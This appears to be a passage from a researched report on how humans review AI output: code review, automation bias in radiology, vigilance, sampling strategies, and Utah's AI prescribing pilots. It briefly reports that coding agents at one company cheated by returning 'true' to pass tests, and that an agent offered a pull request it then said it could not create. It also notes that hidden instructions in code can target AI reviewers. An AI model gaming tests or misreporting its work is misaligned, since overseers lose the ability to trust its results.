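Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, measured how often developers took such advice. They collected 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. When a comment proposed replacement code, they counted the suggestion as adopted if the final code moved closer to it and the project accepted the change.

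| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| Number not adopted | about 11,200 | about 73,400 |

Developers adopted about as many suggestions from AI reviewers as from people, but they had to deal with far more AI suggestions that they didn't use. They adopted about one in six AI suggestions and more than half of the human ones.

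The adoption rate understates how useful the AI reviewers were. The researchers read 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7 per cent were wrong, but in 24 per cent of cases the developer had fixed the problem in another way. If the same were true of all the unadopted suggestions, AI reviewers would have prompted more than twice as many fixes as the adoption figures show. That estimate may be too high, since about 85 per cent of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended without a reply. AI reviewers have probably improved since 2025.

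Better suggestions alone wouldn't let AI replace everything human reviewers do. Over 95 per cent of AI comments pointed out defects or proposed improvements. When people reviewed human-written code, 31 per cent of their comments were about understanding it, such as questions about why the author had removed something.

### When authors can't explain their code

Those questions are harder to answer when an AI wrote the code. Suppose a programmer used to spend three hours writing a change, and a colleague half an hour reviewing it. With AI, the programmer gets a working version in twenty minutes and submits it without studying it. The colleague now has to spend an hour and a half working out what the change is for and why the AI built it that way.

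Total human time falls from three and a half hours to less than two, but the reviewer's share triples. The author gets most of the benefit and has little reason to take more care, especially if managers count merged changes. Among the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed, one had to merge three changes a week, and another said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

Asking the author questions may not help. Some interviewees found that authors passed reviewers' comments to the AI and sent back whatever it produced, so the reviewers were in effect instructing the AI through a colleague. Zhong and colleagues describe an open-source conversation in which an agent offered to move part of its change into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where the pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

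Most conversations are less difficult than that. The same study found 11.8 per cent more back-and-forth over AI-written code, which works out at about one extra comment for every five conversations. But that figure covers only code submitted from an agent's own account, and many people submit AI-written code under their own names.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues call the work that code authors leave undone "reviewability debt". For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, they surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, recruited mainly from open-source projects and through LinkedIn. They asked whether respondents would accept a change without further explanation if it had already passed automated tests. For a tidy-up meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, 52 per cent said they probably would if a human had written it, and 20 per cent said so if AI had. The gap may be exaggerated, because the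 question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned the lack of a human explanation.

Sixty-five per cent of respondents chose a vague or generic description as a reason for putting off an AI-written change, making it the most common reason. About half chose large changes that the author hadn't broken up, and the same share chose missing tests. A good description has also become weaker evidence that the author understands the code, because AI can write it. This may explain why respondents at the large company saw descriptions improve while authors became less able to justify their changes. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers now pay more attention to how authors behave during the review. When judging a newcomer, 82 per cent gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback, compared with 23 per cent for an active GitHub profile.

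*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which appears to use the same survey, found that most respondents trusted AI-written code less than other code at first, but their technical reasons for stopping a review were largely similar for both.

### Reviewing and giving orders

When an AI agent writes a change, reviewers can tell it what to fix. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that about a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with fewer than 2 per cent on human-written changes in the same projects.

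In their study, people reviewed about 30 per cent of AI-written changes and 31 per cent of human-written ones in projects that had both. Across all projects, 61 per cent of the AI-written changes received no review, but many of those were in projects where review is rare, so the figure doesn't show that people ignore AI-written code. People made fewer ordinary comments on the AI-written changes, 0.43 per change compared with 0.74 for human-written ones. That may not mean less work, because giving an agent instructions also takes time.

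It can also be unclear who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40 per cent of agents' changes on GitHub had been examined only by the developer who set the agent to work. Independent review is more common for agents' changes than for human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less common if the developer counts as the author. Either way, a person has spent time checking the agent's work.

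### What reviewers think would help

Newman and colleagues asked which changes to working practice had helped most. The table shows six of the 14 options.

| Remedy | Used it or seen it used | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
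| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before review starts | 41% | 15% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

The last column is biased towards common remedies, because people are unlikely to recommend something they have never seen. Explaining intent is recommended slightly more often than self-review, relative to how often each is used. Training and knowledge-sharing sessions do better still, since only 12 per cent of respondents had come across them but 10 per cent put them in their top two. Extra people and hours do poorly on either measure.

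In a separate question about AI tools, respondents again most favoured a check before human review, this time by AI. Programmers can then deal with the AI's comments before a colleague sees their code.

Self-review shifts some of the checking back to the author, but checking an AI's draft is still review work. It reduces the total only if the author can check faster than a colleague, which is plausible because authors know what they asked for. If half an hour of self-review in the earlier example cut the colleague's time from 90 minutes back to 30, total review time would fall from 90 minutes to 60. These ratings are opinions, though, and the study didn't measure whether any remedy saved time.

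### Should people stop reviewing code?

Some companies would rather remove human review than fix it. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company, whose rules are that people don't write any of the code and that it "must not be reviewed by humans".

The team tests what the software does instead of reading the code. At first its agents cheated, for example by writing code that always returned "true", which can pass a badly written test. The team now describes tasks that a user should be able to complete, and often stores these scenarios outside the code so that agents can't rewrite them to fit the code. An AI judges how many of the attempts would satisfy a user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, which let it run thousands of scenarios an hour. McCarthy gives no failure rates, so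 outsiders can't judge how well this works.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that human review of AI-written code becomes a bottleneck as AI writes faster, and gives false reassurance because people approve code that looks right and has passed its tests. Monperrus proposes that independent AI agents review routine changes and call in a person when they are unsure or the risk is high.

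The survey answers about shallow reading support the first half of this argument. If a reviewer only skims a change, requiring their approval adds delay but little safety. But shallow human review doesn't show that AI review is good enough. Monperrus offers no new data, and much of his evidence concerns how well agents fix bugs, which is a different task from finding bugs in someone else's code.

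Monperrus's proposal also depends on the AI reviewer having different blind spots from the AI author. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which AI reviewed AI-written code, and in 94 per cent of them the agent was reviewing its own work. Monperrus recognises the risk of shared blind spots and suggests using several agents built on different models. He also accepts that an attacker could hide instructions to an AI reviewer inside the code, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

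Other organisations want people to stay involved. Defra, the British environment ministry, calls human review of AI-generated code essential and requires a second reviewer for security-critical parts. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers let agents act with automatic approval. Newman and colleagues cite the cheat sheet as requiring human review of every change.

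Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach radically changes how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. Monperrus would keep a named human approver where the law requires one. He and Defra therefore both want people to check the most sensitive code, and disagree mainly about routine changes. Routine changes are most of what reviewers read, so the outcome greatly affects how many hours they work.

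Newman and colleagues also list Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, among the projects that require human review. Debian's developers chose a milder policy in August 2026. Their nine options included a full ban on AI-assisted contributions, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable*. Under the winning text, quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it.

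This is the same self-review that the surveyed developers rated highest, and the policy doesn't add a second reader. It encourages contributors to disclose AI use but doesn't require them to. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, a Debian maintainer still has only the code to judge by.

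## Does human checking still catch errors when there is more of it?

Debian's policy, like any rule that makes people check AI output, assumes that people who look for mistakes will find them. How many they find depends on three things:

errors caught = items read × error rate × catch rate

The error rate is the share of items that contain a mistake, and the catch rate is the share of those mistakes that reviewers notice. Hours of review and counts of approvals roughly measure how much people read, but they don't measure the catch rate. At the software firm that doubled its output, silent approvals nearly tripled, and we can't tell from the logs how many mistakes got through with them.

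### Cancers the software didn't mark

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning from it, without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. In early laboratory experiments, students monitored a simulated flight with the help of a computer that sometimes gave wrong advice.

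Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found signs of the same bias among professionals. Twenty British screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, on which a program had marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen cases so that the program missed 20 of the 30 cancers, but didn't tell the readers this. Another 19 readers then examined the same films without the marks.

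| Cancers | Number | Found by readers with marks | Found by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The gap was widest, at 25 points, for the cancers with no marks. But the researchers added the second group only after seeing how badly the first had done, so they couldn't assign readers at random. The second group also did 9 points better on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped the first group. That difference may be chance, but if the second group were 9 points better at finding cancer in general, the missing marks would explain 16 of the 25 points.

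Readers had good reason to find an unmarked film reassuring. The program put about two marks on the average case, and most unmarked films were normal in an earlier trial that all 20 readers had taken part in. The program missed about 30 per cent of cancers in that trial, compared with 67 per cent in this one. Some readers don't seem to have noticed the increase. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five thought its marks were more useful.

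### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

A later experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 per cent for inexperienced radiologists, 25 per cent for moderately experienced ones and 46 per cent for very experienced ones. The 80 per cent already includes help from correct suggestions, so these falls overstate the harm of wrong suggestions compared with having no AI. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep a tool that was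 wrong on 12 of 40 scans.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, using real software and the same readers with and without AI. Ten British readers judged 60 mammograms unaided, then again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI.

Judging by their eye movements, the readers were only slightly less attentive with AI. On those cancers they fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This 6 per cent drop seems too small to explain so many extra misses. The readers may have seen the abnormality but dismissed it because it had no mark, as Alberdi and colleagues also suspected of their readers.

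But the readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whose scans the AI had wrongly marked. They may have been less willing to recall anyone the second time. The AI's low scores may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal scan on which the AI's marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it without AI, and two did with AI.

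Experience helped more in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers correctly called the scan clear in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

People can also trust AI too little. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an experiment in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave too little weight to the AI's information.

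### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines missed more radar signals as a flight went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this in the laboratory by asking people to watch a pointer move around a clock-like display and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Detection fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two hours, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In later experiments, at least half of the total decline typically came in the first 15 minutes.

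Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch for them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes three possible causes: people get worse at telling a signal from the background, they become more reluctant to report one, or they stop looking for a while. Mackworth found that urging people to concentrate made no difference, but a break or feedback on their performance did.

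His results apply only partly to review work. A double step on the display lasts only a moment, while a contract or a code change stays available until the reviewer decides, so reviewers who notice their mind wandering can go back and reread.

### Rare mistakes

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In the classic experiment, an artificial baggage-screening task, people's miss rate was about four times as high when targets appeared in 1 per cent of images as when they appeared in half, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

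*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this happens in a real clinic. It slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 American radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session. They missed 12 per cent of the cancers, while the clinic had missed 30 per cent of the same cancers in its daily work. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

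The radiologists knew the session was a test, so rarity wasn't the only difference. It seems unlikely, though, that they tried harder for an experiment than for what they believed were real patients.

Inattention and haste may partly explain the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of displays, and found that mind wandering was the main reason people missed rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses were easy to reduce, which suggests that some are hasty answers.

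As AI improves, its mistakes become rarer, which may make them harder for human checkers to catch. Unusual kinds of mistake may be the hardest. Players of a baggage-search game spotted 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

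### Translators, lawyers and programmers

The evidence from the other three fields is less direct, because measuring a catch rate requires knowing how many mistakes there were. Terribile's revisers worked faster on post-edited translations, but without a count of the errors in those texts, we can't tell whether they missed more. Programmers reported less thorough reviews, but their reports don't measure missed faults either.

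Legal document review has come closest to having an answer key for measuring reviewers' accuracy. In the Enron exercise, where a senior lawyer settled disputed labels, human reviewers found between 25 and 80 per cent of the relevant documents, depending on the request. They worked without AI suggestions, so these figures measure ordinary human error.

The prevalence effect could also weaken the elusion test that lawyers use to check their software, because the lawyers have to recognise the few relevant documents in a sample. In the earlier example, only 0.2 per cent of the sampled documents were relevant, a lower rate than that of cancer in a screening clinic.

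Researchers could test programmers for automation bias directly by giving all reviewers the same code changes with planted faults, and giving only half of them an AI review that reports no faults. The difference in the number of faults the two groups find would measure the bias.

### What each caught error costs

Suppose people read all 100,000 items that an AI produces. At first the AI makes a mistake in 1 item in 100, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes. A better AI then makes a mistake in 1 item in 1,000. Reviewers now rarely see a mistake, and they catch 50 per cent of them.

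| | AI errs in 1 in 100 | AI errs in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 1,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 800 | 50 |
| Missed | 200 | 50 |
| Reads per caught mistake | 125 | 2,000 |

Customers are better off, because only a quarter as many mistakes reach them. But each catch now takes 16 times as many reads. Ten of that comes from the better AI and a factor of 1.6 from the lower catch rate. In general,

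reads per caught error = 1 ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

The catch rates are invented. Evans and colleagues found that the catch rate fell less, from 88 to 70 per cent, when cancers went from half of all cases to about 1 in 100. They didn't test lower rates of cancer.

If cheaper production also raises the volume tenfold and people still read everything, they do a million reads, catch 500 mistakes and miss 500. They spend ten times as many hours as with the worse AI, but catch fewer mistakes and miss more.

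Whether reviewers are worth paying then depends on what a mistake costs. At $1 a read, the cost of catching one mistake rises from $125 to $2,000. If an average mistake costs $500, spending $100,000 to review 100,000 items used to prevent $400,000 of damage and now prevents only $25,000. If an average mistake costs $50,000, the same review still prevents $2.5 million of damage, far more than it costs.

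A manager may also notice that the better AI with no review would let through 100 mistakes, half as many as the old AI with full review. That makes it easy to cut reviewers without customers complaining, even where the remaining mistakes are serious enough to justify keeping the reviewers.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly change 1 in every 1,000 good items, they add about 100 errors per 100,000 items. That was far fewer than the 800 they removed with the old AI, but with the new one they remove only 50, so review makes the output worse unless someone checks their changes.

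### Trust or surrender

People may disagree with AI less often because it has improved or because they have stopped checking it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that either could explain why the share of AI findings of lung clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30 to 12 per cent.

Suppose the AI raises 100 alerts, 12 of them false, and two groups of radiologists each reject 12 per cent of the alerts. Radiologists who know the AI's weaknesses might reject exactly the 12 false ones. The other group might choose almost at random, dismissing ten or eleven real clots and accepting nearly all the false alerts.

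How much radiologists interact with the tool doesn't show whether their checking still catches errors. Those who hovered the mouse over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's positive findings, while the groups that hovered over 8 per cent and 45 per cent of alerts both agreed with 81 per cent.

Later outcomes are more informative, but they can be ambiguous too. Of 35,896 patients scanned with AI, only 1,375 (3.8 per cent) had another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had first diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, neither a radiologist nor the AI found a clot in 54 per cent of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. The patients who had a second scan were also probably not typical of the whole group.

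A hospital could test this more cleanly by slipping known cases into normal work, as Evans and colleagues did, and sometimes attaching a wrong AI answer. If reviewers kept catching these errors while disagreeing less with the AI overall, their trust in it would seem justified. If they caught fewer than before when they could see the wrong answer, but just as many when it was hidden, they would be deferring to the AI even when it was wrong.

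Testing people outside their normal work is a poor substitute for planting fake cases in it. Mousa describes a study of 27 mammographers whose accuracy on a test set had no meaningful link to their accuracy with patients. But planting cases takes effort. Evans and colleagues had to invent names and records and stop the fake cases from producing official reports. They planted only 50 cancers, so the 30 per cent miss rate they found is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Each radiologist saw three or four of the cancers, too few to judge individuals.

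### When people and AI do better together

These findings do not show that AI assistance lowers the catch rate overall, because the experiments deliberately include more AI mistakes than a good tool would make. Suppose AI lowers readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points on the cancers it misses, as in the study by Taib and colleagues, and raises it by 5 points on those it marks. Readers would then catch more cancers with AI than without it as long as the AI missed fewer than about 14 per cent of cancers.

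In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists made about 181 readings for each cancer they found when AI directed second readings to the riskiest scans, compared with about 419 under standard double reading. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of breast screening in which radiologists and AI together did better than either alone.

Smaller studies have found similar results. Hall (2025) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists using AI became slightly better overall at telling cancers from normal scans and took no longer, although neither sensitivity nor specificity clearly changed. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' detection rates closer to those of specialists.

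### Looking before the AI answers

Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own opinion before they look at the AI's. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* supports this. People who searched a mammogram first and then saw the computer's marks missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. But those who searched first missed more of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly, 11 per cent compared with 6 per cent.

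Pesapane's team gave six radiologists AI ratings of 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30 per cent of the ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong ratings in 36 per cent of cases when they saw them before doing their own reading. When they saw them afterwards, they still changed a correct answer to match in 34 per cent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

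Both figures fell by about half when the AI also showed a heatmap of the areas its rating was based on. But the radiologists always did the heatmap session last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In another experiment, deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

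Warnings can help if they are strong enough. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that a mild statement about the software's errors had no effect, while a stronger one reduced over-reliance.

The prevalence effect is harder to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Short breaks may be enough to counter fading attention. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, though the breaks took up about a tenth of the working time.

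Judging each item before seeing the AI's answer takes more time, because the AI can't shorten that reading. If looking at the answer afterwards adds ten seconds per item, 100,000 items need another 278 hours. With the better AI in the worked example, raising the catch rate from 50 to 60 per cent would find ten more mistakes, at about 28 hours each. If a normal read takes a minute, reviewers already spend 33 hours for each mistake they catch, so the extra time would be worthwhile wherever the review itself is.

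## Which ways of limiting human review work?

Careful checking takes more time per item, so an organisation whose volume is growing has to save hours elsewhere. It can accept fewer items (N), have people read fewer of them (r), or make each one quicker to read (t). Each approach tends to let through a different kind of mistake.

### Random samples

Reviewing a fixed-size sample takes the same effort however much the AI produces. Lawyers rely on this when they sample the documents they have left unread.

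Reviewing a sample measures the error rate but corrects few of the errors. If a million items contain 1,000 mistakes, a sample of 3,000 will include about three of them, and correcting those leaves about 997. Sampling protects customers only if people respond to a bad result by stopping the AI or reviewing the rest of the items.

It also works poorly for rare, severe errors. By the statistical rule of three, reviewers would have to read about three million items without finding a disastrous mistake to show that such mistakes happen less than once in a million items. At a minute each, that would take 50,000 hours. If reviewers noticed only half of such mistakes, they would have to read about six million items.

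How people draw the sample matters when errors cluster. Suppose an AI processes a million items in 1,000 equal batches and gets one whole batch wrong. A sample of 3,000 items drawn at random from the million has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad item. Reading three whole batches takes the same effort but has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including the bad one.

Sudden changes are harder to deal with. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 items a day and a person checks ten of them. If an update raises the error rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the checker will find the first new mistake after about ten days on average, by which time about 100 faulty items will have gone out. That one mistake may not alarm anybody, because the old version also produced one in the sample about every 100 days.

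### Sorting by risk

If software can identify which items are likely to be wrong, reviewers can find many more mistakes by reading the same number of items. Suppose 100,000 items contain 100 mistakes, and the tenth that the software ranks as riskiest contains 80 of them. Reviewers who notice 70 per cent of the mistakes in what they read would catch 56 by reading that tenth, compared with about seven by reading a random tenth.

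Sorting may also help reviewers stay alert. In the risky pile, one item in 125 is wrong instead of one in 1,000, which should reduce reviewers' tendency to miss rare targets.

The other 20 mistakes are in the 90,000 items that nobody reads. A random sample of 3,000 from that pile has only about an even chance of including any of them. If the sorter is built on the same model as the AI that produced the items, it may rate that AI's worst mistakes as safe, in which case the risky pile will contain far fewer than 80 of them.

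As with mammograms, hours fall by less than the number of reads, because people are left with the slow cases. If items in the riskiest tenth take twice as long as the average, reading only those items still takes a fifth of the original hours. A manager who keeps the old target for items per hour would push reviewers to rush the cases that most need their attention.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

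An organisation can also start by checking everything and check less as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes medicine. The state can temporarily suspend some of its rules for a company, and on 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults there.

The company's plan has three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes:

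- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards.
- After that, a doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or one that the system has passed to a doctor.

Accounts of the details differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would make 600 in all.

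According to the company, the number of reads per prescription (r) falls from 2 to 1 and then to a little over 0.1. Nolla could therefore have almost 20 times as many patients in the last stage as in the first with the same number of routine reads.

To move to the next stage, Nolla must show 95 per cent agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, so the last stage can't begin before late December 2026.

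The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and leaves the method of review to a safety protocol in Nolla's proposal. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm the AI causes. This gives the company a reason to check more than the protocol requires, at least for harms a patient could trace to the prescription.

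### Can 500 patients support the last step?

Five hundred cases are enough to estimate how often doctors agree with the AI. If they agree in 95 per cent of cases, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

They reveal much less about rare harm. Suppose 500 patients have used prescriptions that no doctor approved in advance, and none has been seriously harmed. The true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 120 of the next 20,000 patients. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm among the first 500.

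A rate of 0.6 per cent is very unlikely for acne creams, which doctors have prescribed for decades. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, none of them taken by mouth, and it doesn't handle severe acne. These limits justify the last step more than the 500 cases do, because they restrict the damage a wrong choice can cause.

The limits don't help if the patient has something other than acne. Suppose one user in 2,000 has a skin cancer that looks like a spot. A group of 500 patients would have only a 22 per cent chance of including at least one such person, so the first two stages would probably not test whether the AI can recognise the cancer. In the last stage, a 10 per cent sample would miss any given case nine times out of ten. Nolla's weekly check-ins might catch a missed case, since patients who aren't improving go to a clinician.

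Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If doctors had found no dangerous recommendations in those cases, the upper limit for such recommendations would fall to 0.03 per cent. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations. They may have disagreed with up to 4 per cent, and a disagreement could be about a dangerous mistake or a choice between two similar creams.

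Utah has more experience with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10 per cent, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class is sensible, because a good record with one type of drug is weak evidence of how the AI will do with another.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the gradual reduction in human review, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

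The early results are encouraging but limited. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

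Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI in 91 per cent of cases at first and in 97 per cent after a second review. So the second review settled about two thirds of the disagreements in the AI's favour. Some of the first doctors were probably wrong. But the state describes a further review only for cases in which the doctor and the AI disagreed. Such a review can raise the agreement rate but never lower it, and it cannot catch a mistake that the AI and the first doctor both made.

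Yesil also points out that agreement measures whether the AI follows the protocol, not whether patients avoid harm over time. A renewal can look correct at the time and still let a patient go too long without an examination.

Tapering also creates review work for the regulator, which has to read the monthly reports and decide when each company may move to the next stage. Utah has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots.

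### Limits on what people may submit

Organisations that review work from the public can try to limit how much they receive. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the cap a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and its moderators were seeing more papers with little substance.

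Submissions then rose by 4 per cent, from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has an extra day, so submissions per day rose by only about 1 per cent. They might have risen faster without the cap.

Still, a cap per person can't do much about growth that comes from more people submitting. Suppose 20,000 scientists submit one paper a month each and 500 submit ten each, for a total of 25,000. A cap of two cuts the total to 21,000, but if the number of occasional submitters then grows by a fifth, the total returns to 25,000. Co-authors can also get around the cap by taking turns submitting. And the cap applies equally to good and bad papers, so a productive scientist has to wait while two weak papers from someone else are reviewed.

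Caps work better where a few accounts produce much of the volume, as in some of the public AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied. But those projects had accepted the changes, so their owners may not want a cap.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. He wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that fewer than 5 per cent of reports were genuine in 2025, down from more than 15 per cent before. Maintainers therefore had to read an average of at least 20 reports to find a real flaw, up from about seven. Removing the payment discourages people who submit whatever an AI produces, but it may also discourage skilled researchers.

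In the same month, tldraw, a company that publishes the code of its drawing software, decided to automatically close pull requests from outsiders. This leaves almost no outside code to review, but the company also loses any good fixes that outsiders would have written. The policy suits a company with paid programmers better than a volunteer project that depends on newcomers.

### Checks by the author

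A milder way to reduce the load is to require authors to test and explain their work before a colleague sees it. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated this among the most helpful remedies, and Debian now expects it of people who use AI.

Suppose a team's programmers submit 100 changes a week and colleagues spend half an hour reviewing each, for a total of 50 hours. The team then asks authors to spend half an hour testing and explaining each change before review. Authors drop 30 of the changes because they aren't worth the extra work, and the other 70 take a colleague 20 minutes each.

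Colleagues spend 23 hours checking changes instead of 50, but authors spend 35, so the total rises to 58. The rule may still be worthwhile if experienced reviewers are scarce and authors are not. The number of changes falls because the person who decides whether to submit a change also has to do some of the checking.

That deterrent weakens as AI gets better at writing tests and explanations. If an author can produce both in a minute without reading the code, the tests and explanations are no longer evidence that anyone has checked it. Even an honest author may miss a mistake that comes from misunderstanding the task. Self-revision at the United Nations carried the same risk, because translators who had misread the original could easily misread it again.

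### Flaws found faster than people fix them

When the volume of AI findings has no limit, fixes can lag behind reports, as the search for security flaws shows. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and 4,866 more that had gone to maintainers.

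AI can search many programs at once, but each report goes to the few people who maintain that program. They have to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and release a new version. If reproducing and judging each flaw took two hours, the 4,866 reports would take about 9,700 hours, not counting the fixes. Many maintainers are volunteers, and their number doesn't grow when Anthropic finds more flaws.

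The gap could also have more innocent causes. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without the ledger showing it, and judged others to be too minor to fix or not flaws at all.

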